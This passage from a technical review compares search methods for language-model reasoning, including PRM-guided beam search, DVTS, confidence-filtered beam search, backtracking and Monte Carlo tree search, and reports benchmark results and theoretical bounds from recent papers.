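Beeching, Tunstall and Rush therefore divided the search into N/M separate trees, a method they call diverse verifier tree search (DVTS). With N = 16 and M = 4, there are four trees. In each tree, the model writes four candidate steps, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one and has the model write four continuations of it. The search compares steps only within a tree, so an overrated step can displace better ones in only one of the four. The disadvantage is that a tree with a bad first step still uses its full quarter of the budget.

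Beam search remained better at small N, but DVTS was better at large N, mainly on easy and medium problems. This is what one would expect if the loss of variety had caused much of the earlier decline.

### A test on 23 problem sets

In a broader comparison, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found no overall benefit from search. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, with the PRM from the same model family on 23 problem sets, ranging from school-level word problems to the AIME competition.

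| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Keep 1 chain, try 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 |
| Beam search: keep 4 chains, try 6 next steps for each | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |
| Coverage of the 8 solutions | 79.8% | 82 |

The differences in accuracy between best-of-8, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) are not statistically significant. But beam search generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and MCTS about 11 times as many. The search that keeps a single chain generated the fewest tokens of any method in the table and was only 1.1 points less accurate than best-of-8.

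Greedy best-first search always extends the chain with the highest score, however short that chain is, so it can keep returning to early steps. It reached a finished answer only 53% of the time, which explains most of its low accuracy.

The results for the individual problem sets are more favourable to search than the averages. On MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, MCTS scored only 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without that set, MCTS would average 73.0% and best-of-8 72.6%. On the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, best-of-8 solved 9, beam search 14 and MCTS 15. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct on only 13 of these problems, so search may have found some solutions that eight separate attempts would miss. With so few problems, the difference could still be chance, and more independent solutions might have closed the gap with the same compute.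 But the difference fits the earlier finding that search helps most on problems that are hard for the model but not out of reach.

To find out why search did not help more, Cinquin and colleagues measured how closely the PRM's scores tracked whether the final answer was correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-N relies mostly on the more accurate late scores, while beam search must discard chains based on the early ones. The correlation was also lower on problem sets that the PRM had not seen in training.

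Some of this decline is unavoidable, because even a perfect evaluator cannot predict which mistakes the model will make later. The average solution also had fewer than ten steps, so the early figure comes only from longer solutions, probably to harder problems. Other results are better evidence of a flaw in the PRM. When the search kept a single chain, trying 20 next steps was no better than trying six (71.2% against 71.6%). Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the PRM's score is too small to justify sampling another. Its accuracy was 71.4%. If higher scores reliably meant better steps, both changes should have raised accuracy.

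The gap between best-of-8 and coverage shows that the PRM also misjudges finished solutions. Part of that gap comes from guessing, since eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. But the gap was also 13.5 points on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

The study tested one model with one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect the same outcome for other PRMs with similar weaknesses, but pairs of model and PRM can differ greatly.

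### Matching the evaluator to the model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested many more pairs in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, combining models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with PRMs from four families. They compared best-of-N, beam search and DVTS on the 500 MATH problems and the 2024 AIME.

Whether search was worth using could depend on the PRM. When Llama 3.1 8B generated the solutions, search improved steadily with the budget under PRMs from the Skywork and Qwen2.5-Math families, but did worse than majority voting under the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs. The Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs were trained on other models' solutions, as was the PRM that failed for Snell and colleagues. That can't fully explain the difference, because the Skywork and Qwen PRMs weren't trained on Llama 3.1's solutions either. They may be better at finding errors.

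PRM scores can also reflect irrelevant features of the training data, such as solution length. Two of the RLHFlow PRMs started from the same base model, but one was trained on solutions averaging 237 tokens and the other on solutions averaging 333. At the same budget, search guided by the second generated nearly twice as many tokens. In one example, the first PRM gave high scores to short, wrong solutions. Liu and colleagues also found PRMs that gave low scores to correct steps, missed clear errors or marked the wrong step as the error. These mistakes occurred even on problems from MATH, a dataset used to train the PRMs.

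The best method also depended on the model that wrote the solutions. Liu and colleagues defined difficulty by fixed success-rate thresholds, because strong models solve most MATH problems easily and dividing the problems into five equal groups would label some easy ones as hard.

| Size of model | Easy (solved over 50% of the time) | Medium (10–50%) | Hard (under 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion parameters | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
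| 7 to 32 billion | DVTS | DVTS | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

This helps reconcile the earlier results. Beeching, Tunstall and Rush saw large gains with a 1-billion-parameter model that needed help with many steps. The model Cinquin and colleagues tested already solved most problems in a single attempt, so step-by-step selection had less to improve.

Extra computation also helps less as models improve. With the best settings for each model, accuracy on MATH rose from 26.0% to 66.2% for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 39.0% for majority voting. For Qwen2.5-72B, it rose from 83.8% to 91.8%, compared with 87.2% for majority voting. These gains are optimistic because a user would have to know the best settings in advance.

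Training a model to reason at length improved results on hard problems more than adding search to an ordinary model. With a 72-billion-parameter PRM, Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.0% of the MATH problems and 11 of the 30 AIME problems. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 92.4% of the MATH problems and 19 of the AIME problems with a single chain per problem. Combining the two approaches, by giving the distilled model a PRM and extra computation, raised its AIME total to 25.

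Better training methods for PRMs continue to improve beam search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B to generate steps and kept four chains during the search. With 12 continuations per chain, search guided by a 4-billion-parameter PRM trained on both step labels and final answers was 4.9% more accurate on MATH than search guided by an evaluator trained on final answers alone. The evaluator trained on final answers was still competitive, and it did much better than a PRM trained on automatically generated step labels.

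### Reading the model's internal states

A PRM is usually a language model with billions of parameters, and it has to process text that another model has just processed. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the internal states that the other model already computes as it writes. A small network, or probe, with fewer than 10 million parameters takes these states as input and estimates the chance that a step is correct. Training the probe requires no rollouts, because a language model, either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solution, labels the steps after seeing the correct answer. Training took four GPU-hours on 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems.

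The researchers ran beam search with Qwen3-8B in its mode without long reasoning. The search kept five chains and tried five continuations of each. The table compares the probe that did best on average with the Qwen PRM that Cinquin and colleagues tested, and also shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy with a single chain.

| Problems | Single chain | Beam search with the PRM | Beam search with the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
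| MATH | 92.4% | 88.1% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| ProofNet (university proofs) | 74.1% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| Trip planning | 8.1% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Calendar planning | 23.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| StrategyQA | 86.8% | 79.2% | 96.7% |
| ScienceQA | 92.7% | 83.6% | 96.7% |

The probe's main advantage is outside mathematics. On the two sets of general questions, search with the PRM was less accurate than a single chain, while search with the probe was more accurate. Both were trained only on mathematics, but the internal states the probe reads probably contain signs of uncertainty that are similar across subjects. The probe also ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the PRMs. However, each language model needs its own probe because internal states differ between models.

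The large gains on ProofNet warrant some caution, because DeepSeek-R1 both labelled the steps used to train this probe and graded the answers on every set except GSM8K. Search could therefore favour proofs that DeepSeek-R1 tends to mark correct, whether or not they are. The PRM scored almost as high on ProofNet, however, so this bias can explain only a small part of the gain.

On MATH, both searches did worse than a single chain. Ni and colleagues tested three other versions of the probe, and the best reached 90.3%, still below the single chain's 92.4%. Most of these problems are easy for Qwen3-8B, and beam search also did worst on easy problems in the experiments with PaLM 2-S*. When the model wrote ten complete solutions and the same evaluators only chose among them, accuracy was between 92.7% and 94.4%.

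## What has been proved about pruning partial chains

In experiments so far, beam search has beaten independent sampling on some problems and lost to it on others. Theorists have begun to work out when pruning is certain to help and when it can fail. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a beam search in which each step is a single token. The search ranks partial chains by how likely the language model is to write them, rather than by PRM scores, and a reward model scores only the finished chains.

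### Coverage coefficients

He and colleagues define the token-level coverage C at each step as 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the right next token when all earlier tokens are right. Sequence-level coverage is the product of these numbers over the whole chain. These coefficients are the average number of draws needed to get the right token or the right chain once. Unlike pass@N, which is also called coverage, they are higher for harder problems.

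Suppose a chain has 20 choices and p is 0.5 for each. Token-level coverage is 2, and sequence-level coverage is 2²⁰, or about a million. By the same reasoning as for the Game of 24, sampling whole chains would take about 20 million tokens, and an ideal search with a perfect evaluator would take about 40.

The ideal search saves the most tokens when the difficulty is spread over many choices. If one token has a probability of 0.01 and the other 19 each have a probability of 0.99, generating a correct chain takes about 121 attempts, or 2,400 tokens. The ideal search needs about 120 tokens, which is a factor of 20 fewer, compared with a factor of half a million in the example above.

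### How rare tokens crowd out the right one

In a real search, the right token is unknown. The search that He and colleagues analysed draws N next tokens for each partial chain and estimates a token's probability as its share of the draws. It multiplies these estimates along each chain and keeps the b chains with the highest products.

He and colleagues constructed a case in which this search loses the right answer at least half the time if N is at most C²/16. The proof applies when C is at least 50 and the beam width is between 2 and N/2.

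To see why, take C = 50, so the right first token has a probability of 2%. The other 98% is spread evenly over a million wrong tokens. In 156 draws, which is the limit C²/16, the right token appears about three times. Nearly all the other draws are different wrong tokens that appear once each. The second choice is just as hard after the right first token, but after a wrong one the model writes one of two continuations, each with probability one half.

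| Partial chain | True probability | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right first token | 2% | 1.9% |
| A wrong first token that appeared once | 0.0001% | 0.64% |
| Right first and second tokens | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Wrong first token and one continuation | 0.00005% | 0.32% |

Any token that appears gets an estimate of at least 1/156, however improbable it is. The wrong two-token chains therefore score almost nine times as high as the right one, even though the right one is about 800 times as likely. Each wrong first token in the beam produces two such chains, so they soon fill the beam. The requirement is quadratic because the right chain scores about 1/C² and the wrong ones about 1/(2N), so the right one is safe from pruning only if N is greater than about C²/2.

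The example is a worst case, since real models usually concentrate their probability on a few plausible tokens. The failure also depends on estimating probabilities from samples. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can read the exact probabilities, so they would not overrate a token that appeared once.

### Filtering out low-confidence tokens

Confidence-filtered beam search discards any token whose estimated probability is below a threshold before it ranks the chains. In the example, a token must appear at least twice in 156 draws to meet a 1% threshold, which removes nearly all the wrong tokens. The right token passes about 82% of the time, so N must be several times C to make discarding it reasonably unlikely.

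He and colleagues prove that the number of draws needed per partial chain grows almost linearly with C when the chain length and the correct chain's likelihood advantage are fixed. The total number of draws grows polynomially with chain length. Comparable guarantees for best-of-N depend on sequence-level coverage, so the number of draws they require can grow exponentially with chain length.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants are large. For C = 50, the theorem requires at least 11,000 draws per partial chain, about 70 times C²/16. This requirement drops below C²/16 only for C above about 7,400. The theorem's threshold depends on the probability of the right token, which the user does not know. In practice, He and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 times the frequency of the most common token at that point.

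The reward model that chooses among the finished chains is another source of error, adding 2√(S × ε²) to the bound, where S is sequence-level coverage and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on chains that the language model typically writes. With S at a million, keeping this term below 0.1 requires an ε² of about 2 in a billion. The right chain is so rare that a reward model can score it very inaccurately and still have a tiny average error. He and colleagues prove that some problems do incur a loss of this order. A version of the search that returns the most likely surviving chain avoids this error because it doesn't use a reward model.

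### Tests on simulated and real models

He and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated language model with 100 possible tokens and chains of ten tokens. When a single chain had a 1% chance of being right, filtered beam search was clearly more accurate than plain beam search, best-of-N and majority voting. At 30%, most methods were about equally accurate. In another test, each token had an average chance of 0.8 of being right. As chains grew to 40 tokens, the methods that sample whole chains soon became much less accurate, while both beam searches lost less accuracy. The simulator defines the right answer as the most likely chain, which favours a search that prunes by likelihood.

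They also gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base 500 multiplications of 4 × 4 integer matrices. The beam searches kept two chains and drew 12 tokens for each.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens drawn per problem (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 30.4% | 16.8 |
| Best-of-N | 33.2% | 16.8 |
| Plain beam search | 37.2% | 18.6 |
| Filtered beam search | 38.8% | 16.2 |

Filtering added only eight correct answers out of 500, which could be chance. Beam width mattered more. Plain beam search reached 53.6% accuracy with eight chains, though a wider beam also samples more tokens. At that width, filtering raised accuracy to 55.0% with a threshold of 0.15 times the top frequency but lowered it to 48.0% with a threshold of 0.3 times.

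All methods sampled at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common than they are under the model's own probabilities. Beam search partly undoes this by favouring frequent tokens. The comparison has no baseline that samples just one chain at low temperature, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from search.

### When the right chain is not the likeliest

The guarantee for filtered beam search requires the correct partial chain to be more likely than every other partial chain of the same length, by a factor that grows with the length. Some of those chains differ from the correct one only in their last token, so the correct token must always be the model's most likely next token. Choosing the most likely token at each step would then produce the right answer, so under this assumption search is useful only to someone who cannot see the model's probabilities.

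Beam search is more useful when a few rival chains are more likely than the right one. He and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee still holds if there are at most b − 1 such rivals at each length. But a single high-probability wrong start can branch into many high-probability continuations, so the number of rivals may soon exceed this limit.

Without any such condition, more sampling may not help. In one counterexample, the right token has a probability of 1/8, a wrong one has 7/8, and the search keeps one chain. The search loses the right answer at least three quarters of the time for any number of samples N. With many samples this is almost certain to happen, because the estimates become accurate and the wrong token is more likely. Eight independent samples would include the right token 66% of the time, and a good reward model could then pick it out.

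The analysis also assumes a single best answer, whereas a mathematics problem usually has many correct write-ups. He and colleagues can allow for this by following one correct write-up, but it must then be more likely than all the others, including the other correct ones. The proof does not use the fact that any of several surviving chains would be acceptable.

### How pruning errors compound

Pruning errors compound over a long chain, whatever evaluator the search uses. Suppose an evaluator keeps the right partial chain 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent. The chain then has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 steps and a 0.6% chance of surviving 100. For a 90% chance of surviving 20 steps, the evaluator must keep the right chain 99.5% of the time at each step.

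A 36% chance of success is still far better than one in a million. If the user can check the final answer, finding a correct one would take about three searches on average. But repeated searches may fail together if the evaluator is biased. The tests on 23 problem sets also suggested that PRMs are least reliable early in a solution.

Having no step evaluator can be worse. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that some simple generation tasks require at least 2^(D−1) queries on average without one, where D is the length of the output. An output of 20 binary digits would take over 500,000 queries on average.

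### Backtracking with an imperfect evaluator

A search can limit the damage from a bad score by undoing its decisions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) considers an evaluator that always lags one step behind. Such an evaluator can show that the last step was a mistake, though it cannot help choose the next one.

VGB is a random walk that can add a step or delete the last one. The weight for adding a step is the model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the resulting chain. The weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current chain. Suppose the current chain has an estimated value of 0.2 and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two next steps. If those steps lead to chains with estimated values of 0.1 and 0.3, their weights are 0.05 and 0.15, so a move deletes the last step 50% of the time. If the evaluator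 detects an earlier mistake in these longer chains and estimates their values at 0.01 and 0.03 instead, a move deletes the last step 91% of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not build up if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value (for example, between half and double) and the search can check finished answers exactly. A run needs about H² moves for a chain of H steps, although it may take several runs to end on a complete chain. This is far faster than sampling whole chains, which takes exponential time.

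An evaluator that gives a good partial chain a score near zero breaks this condition. Evaluators are normally trained to have a small average error on the model's usual chains, but this isn't enough to meet the condition, because correct chains can be too rare to affect the average. Backtracking also requires finding errors soon after they occur. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves that, for models that reflect within a single chain, finding mistakes late can remove the advantage over independent sampling.

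Beam search can drop the best answers even when it ranks chains by their exact values. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, an answer consists of 20 binary digits. Any answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so these answers earn 1/1024 on average. A beam search of width 512 or less drops every chain that starts with 0, including those that lead to the best answers. The example depends on partial credit. If answers are either right or wrong and the search considers every next step, following the highest exact value always leads to a right answer.

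Longer chains need more accurate scores. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure error as the relative gap between a partial chain's score and the average score of its possible next steps. If this error is at most about 1/T for a chain of T steps, the computation needed for search grows polynomially with T. With larger errors, it can grow exponentially in the worst case. An error of 5% per step can compound to a factor of 2.7 over 20 steps but to about 17,000 over 200. An error of 1/T never compounds to more than a factor of 2.72, so it also satisfies the constant-factor condition for VGB.

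Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* that particle filtering, like backtracking, can tolerate imperfect scores. Particle filtering keeps a population of partial chains and copies or drops them at random, favouring those whose scores have risen. Because it extends many chains at once, its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, while VGB's grows at least with the square of that number. With 32 chains, particle filtering beat best-of-32 on most of the 500 MATH problems. But PRMs closer to the true values did not give higher accuracy, and often gave lower accuracy, so the theory doesn't yet explain which PRMs work best in practice.

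The experiments with VGB covered brackets, short Python tests and sentences without the letter "e". *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea on mathematics, using Qwen2.5-7B and four problem sets. Its search keeps old partial chains so that it can return to them. Adding this to one form of particle filtering raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 53.8% with almost the same number of generated tokens.

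A search that keeps old chains but always extends the highest-scoring ones never returns to those it passed over, because the chains it has just extended already scored at least as high. Tran and colleagues therefore rank only a random subset of the stored chains in each round, so a chain with an unfairly low score can still be extended later. This raised average accuracy from 51.6% to 54.7%. Ordinary beam search reached 52.1% and generated more than twice as many tokens.

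## Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value network

Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a partial chain it passed over. Its best-known success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program, without losing any. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because a neural network steered its search towards promising moves. Extra thinking time also improved AlphaZero's play more than Stockfish's.

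Since 2023, researchers have applied the same kind of search to language models. It has worked well on puzzles and planning tasks, but on school mathematics it has barely beaten simpler methods using the same amount of compute, and in one set of experiments larger searches gave worse answers.

### From chess moves to sentences

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result of the game. For a language model, the position is the question plus the partial chain of reasoning. The language model supplies the probabilities, and a value network estimates the chance that the chain will reach a correct answer.

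In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) built such a system around Llama 2 7B. On reasoning tasks, each move is a sentence or line, since single tokens would make the tree very deep. A program can't list every possible sentence the way it can list legal chess moves, so the language model samples a few candidates at each point, at most 6 on the school-level problems of GSM8K and 20 in the Game of 24. If the sample contains no good step, the search cannot find one later. Raising the limit from 6 to 50 in the Game of 24 increased the success rate from 41.6% to 74.5%.

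To train the value network for GSM8K, Feng and colleagues had the language model write up to 51 different solutions to each training problem. A program checked the final answers, and every step in a solution received the same label, 1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. Like a PRM trained on soft labels, the network learned to predict the average label of similar partial chains. If 70% of them end correctly, that average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. (With labels of 1 and 0, it would be 0.7, the chance of success itself.)

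This takes less computation than *Math-Shepherd*, which generates eight more completions from every step. The labels are noisier, because a correct step gets −1 whenever a later mistake makes the solution wrong, but averaging over many solutions removes much of the noise.

The value network can also share the language model's layers and add only a small output layer, or value head. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the time to evaluate the candidate sentences at one node fell from 1.03 to 0.12 seconds, because the system could reuse the language model's computation.

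### The four phases and the PUCT rule

MCTS repeats a cycle of four phases. One cycle is a simulation:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the question and walks down the tree, choosing one step at each node, until it reaches a leaf (a partial chain with no continuations yet).
2. **Expansion.** The language model writes several next steps for the leaf, and the search adds them to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network estimates the leaf's value. Older forms of MCTS run a rollout to the end instead.
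4. **Backpropagation.** The search includes this estimate in the average value of every step on the path and adds one to each step's visit count.

In the selection phase, AlphaZero-style searches use the PUCT rule (predictor upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

a* = argmax over a of [ Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)) ]

Here s is the current partial chain and a is a candidate next step. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that passed through a, and Q(s, a) is their average value. P(s, a) is the probability the language model gives to a, scaled so that the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. The sum Σ runs over all candidates b at this node, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. Argmax means the search picks the step with the highest total.

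In the train question from the start of this report, suppose that nine simulations in total have passed through the three possible first steps and that c is 1. The square root of the total visit count is then 3.

| First step | P | N | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 09:40 to 13:15 is 3 h 35 min | 0.3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B: 09:40 to 13:15 is 4 h 35 min | 0.5 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.21 | 0.76 |
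| C: 09:40 to 13:00 is 3 h 20 min | 0.2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.30 | 0.70 |

The search selects A, although B has a higher average value and a higher probability under the language model. Suppose this simulation ends at the step that subtracts the stop, and the value network gives that step 0.9. A's average rises to (2 × 0.50 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63 and its total to 0.87, so the next simulation selects A again. C's total rises from 0.70 to 0.72 without a visit, because the overall visit count has grown. With enough simulations, MCTS will return to C, which the beam search of width two dropped permanently.

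After a fixed number of simulations, the program commits to the step with the most visits and starts a new search from there. Feng and colleagues ran only five simulations per step on GSM8K and the Game of 24.

### Early results

One of the first systems to apply MCTS to a language model's reasoning had no value network. In RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, introduced, LLaMA-33B proposes a step and then predicts the situation that would result, such as which blocks lie on which. The search runs a rollout to the end and scores the steps with a mixture of signals. These include the probability of the step, the model's verdict on its own reasoning and the agreement among repeated answers. The selection rule is UCT, an older relative of PUCT that ignores the language model's probabilities:

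a* = argmax over a of [ Q(s, a) + w × √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ) ]

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the current node, and w plays the role of c.

On Blocksworld, a task about stacking blocks in a given order, RAP with 20 simulations solved 88% of the four-step problems and 42% of the six-step problems. With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model solved 2% of the four-step problems and none of the six-step ones. Some of this gain came from outside the model, because RAP, unlike the chain of thought, offered only legal moves and rewarded states that met more of the goal's conditions.

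The gain was smaller on GSM8K, where RAP with ten simulations and a final vote reached 51.6%, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten chains. RAP also used much more computation, because each simulation samples several sub-questions and answers them repeatedly.

Feng and colleagues' trained value network was better at evaluating steps than a prompted model. In the Game of 24, with Llama 2 7B proposing steps, a search that kept the highest-valued step solved 64.8% of the puzzles using the value network and 21.0% using GPT-3.5 as the evaluator. The value network had an advantage because it was trained on 1,000 other Game of 24 puzzles.

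Feng and colleagues also compared their AlphaZero-style search with generating complete chains of reasoning, using a similar number of tokens for each. They used a trained evaluator to choose among the chains, usually by a weighted vote.

| Task | Tree search | Tokens | Complete chains | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.9% | 561 | 52.3% | 500 |
| Game of 24 | 63.3% | 412 | 50.6% | 684 |
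| PrOntoQA (logical deduction) | 99.4% | 190 | 83.2% | 273 |
| Chess endgames (games won) | 96.9% | 797 | 73.8% | 782 |

The search made no difference on GSM8K but helped considerably on the other three tasks. A chess endgame can take many moves, and one illegal move loses the game, so checking each move clearly helps. Feng and colleagues set c to zero for chess, which removes PUCT's exploration bonus, so the good result there came from the value estimates.

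### More search, lower accuracy

These searches used a few hundred tokens per problem. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, made them much larger by increasing the width and depth of the tree and the number of simulations. They again used Llama 2 7B and compared the standard AlphaZero-style search with their variant, ReSCALE.

| Problems | Tokens per problem | Standard search | ReSCALE |
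|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small budget | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game of 24, small budget | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game of 24, medium | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game of 24, large | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

When the budget increased from medium to large, the standard search's accuracy fell by 3.1 points on GSM8K and 1.4 points on the Game of 24, while ReSCALE continued to improve. Each figure is an average over several settings of width, depth and simulations. Accuracy at these two budgets typically varied by about one point between settings, so the drop on GSM8K is fairly clear, but the one on the Game of 24 is less certain.

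Even where ReSCALE works as intended, the extra tokens improve accuracy on GSM8K only slightly. Going from the small to the large budget uses roughly ten times as many tokens and raises accuracy by 3.3 points. The best single setting of the standard search reached 58.8% at the small budget, slightly above ReSCALE's average at the large budget, but a user would have to find that setting first.

Best-of-32 with the same value network scored 53.4% on GSM8K using 3,500 tokens, about a fifth of what the large searches used. Ugadiarov and colleagues did not test independent sampling with 16,000 tokens. Their best-of-32 also returned the single highest-scoring solution, which may not be the best way to choose an answer. In earlier experiments by Feng and colleagues, which used the same base model but a different evaluator, a weighted vote over ten solutions reached 56.4% with 1,000 tokens. The evidence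 for search is much stronger in the Game of 24, where best-of-32 solved 54.1% with 2,500 tokens and both searches did far better at every budget.

The results are useful for comparing search rules. But because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, they don't show whether a modern reasoning model would benefit from either search.

### Sequential Halving

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined search trees that had led the standard method to wrong answers. They found that visits were concentrated on a few steps, and more so with larger search budgets. Because the method chooses the step with the most visits, a step that looks good early can be chosen even when the search has hardly explored the alternatives.

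This behaviour partly follows from what such rules are designed to achieve. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) distinguishes between maximising the total value over all simulations and maximising the value of the final choice. The total matters to a gambler who pays for every pull of a slot machine, but a search over reasoning steps should maximise the value of the final choice, because trying a poor step wastes only computation.

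To choose among the next steps at the current root of the tree, ReSCALE uses Sequential Halving, an older algorithm designed for this purpose. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, it divides the simulations equally among three rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round.

| Round | Candidates | Simulations for each | Total for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
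| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Every candidate gets at least one simulation, and the last two have seven each. Visit counts therefore can't decide between them.

ReSCALE also changes how the search picks the initial candidates. It adds a random number, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and takes the eight highest. This is equivalent to drawing eight different candidates at random, with the more probable ones more likely to appear. After each round, the score of a candidate is

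random number + log P + (50 + highest visit count) × value

The large multiplier makes the value estimate dominate the score. After the first round, raising a step's value by 0.1 adds 5.1 to its score, more than multiplying its probability by 100 would add. Lower in the tree, a separate rule keeps each step's share of the visits close to a target based on its probability and value.

ReSCALE reached 60.1% on GSM8K with 50 simulations and up to 24 candidates per node. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by only 1.7. Since the value network stayed the same, its errors alone can't explain why the standard search got worse.

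Researchers originally combined Gumbel sampling with Sequential Halving to help game-playing programs learn better from few simulations (*MiniZero*, 2023). With Llama 2, however, ReSCALE did slightly worse than the standard search at the small budget and outperformed it on both tasks only at the large budget.

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) identifies another weakness of PUCT. The rule does not account for how many tokens remain, so a search may open new branches when it should be finishing the ones it has.

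### Counting different wordings as one idea

Visit counts can also mislead because two sentences can express the same idea. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three branches from a real search. The first two make the same substitution in different words and reach the same quadratic equation, while the third uses another method. After eight visits to the first branch and one to each of the others, UCT treats the second and third as equally unexplored. A search can therefore spend many simulations on rewordings of one approach.

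Zhang and colleagues replace the separate visit counts with a learned estimate that similar branches share. Each time the language model writes a token during the search, the system pairs the model's internal state with a new list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1. A small network learns to predict the flips from the state. Since coin flips are unpredictable, its best output for a state that has occurred n times is the average of the n flips. The expected square of that average is 1/n, so the output shrinks as n grows, and the system can estimate n from it. Similar states produce similar outputs, so a visit to one wording also raises the estimated count for similar wordings.

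Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that if every inferior approach has m equivalent wordings, a search that keeps a separate count for each wording eventually loses m times as much reward as one that shares a count among them.

Across five sets of mathematics problems, the learned counts raised average accuracy by 3.79 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 points with Qwen3-4B. Both language models had trained with the learned counts, which may have biased the comparison in favour of the counts. Unlike SSDP, which merges similar branches, the method keeps every branch in the tree for later simulations.

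### Why MCTS is slow to serve

Each simulation chooses its path using the values and visit counts that earlier simulations updated. A server can therefore generate all 32 chains in best-of-32 at the same time, but it has to run 32 simulations one after another. Running independent copies of the search avoids the wait, but the copies grow similar trees and return similar results, according to *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

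In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run several simulations at once in the same tree and count each one as a visit as soon as it starts. In the train example, if a second simulation begins while the first is still exploring A, A has three visits instead of two. This lowers A's total to 0.74, below B's 0.78, so the second simulation explores B.

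Running simulations in parallel makes a search faster but does not reduce its total computation. On a busy server, a long search also delays other requests, so Kim and colleagues added two rules for stopping early. Each simulation in their search completes a reasoning chain and scores it with a PRM instead of a value network. One rule, positive early exit, comes from earlier work and ends the search once a solution scores above a threshold.

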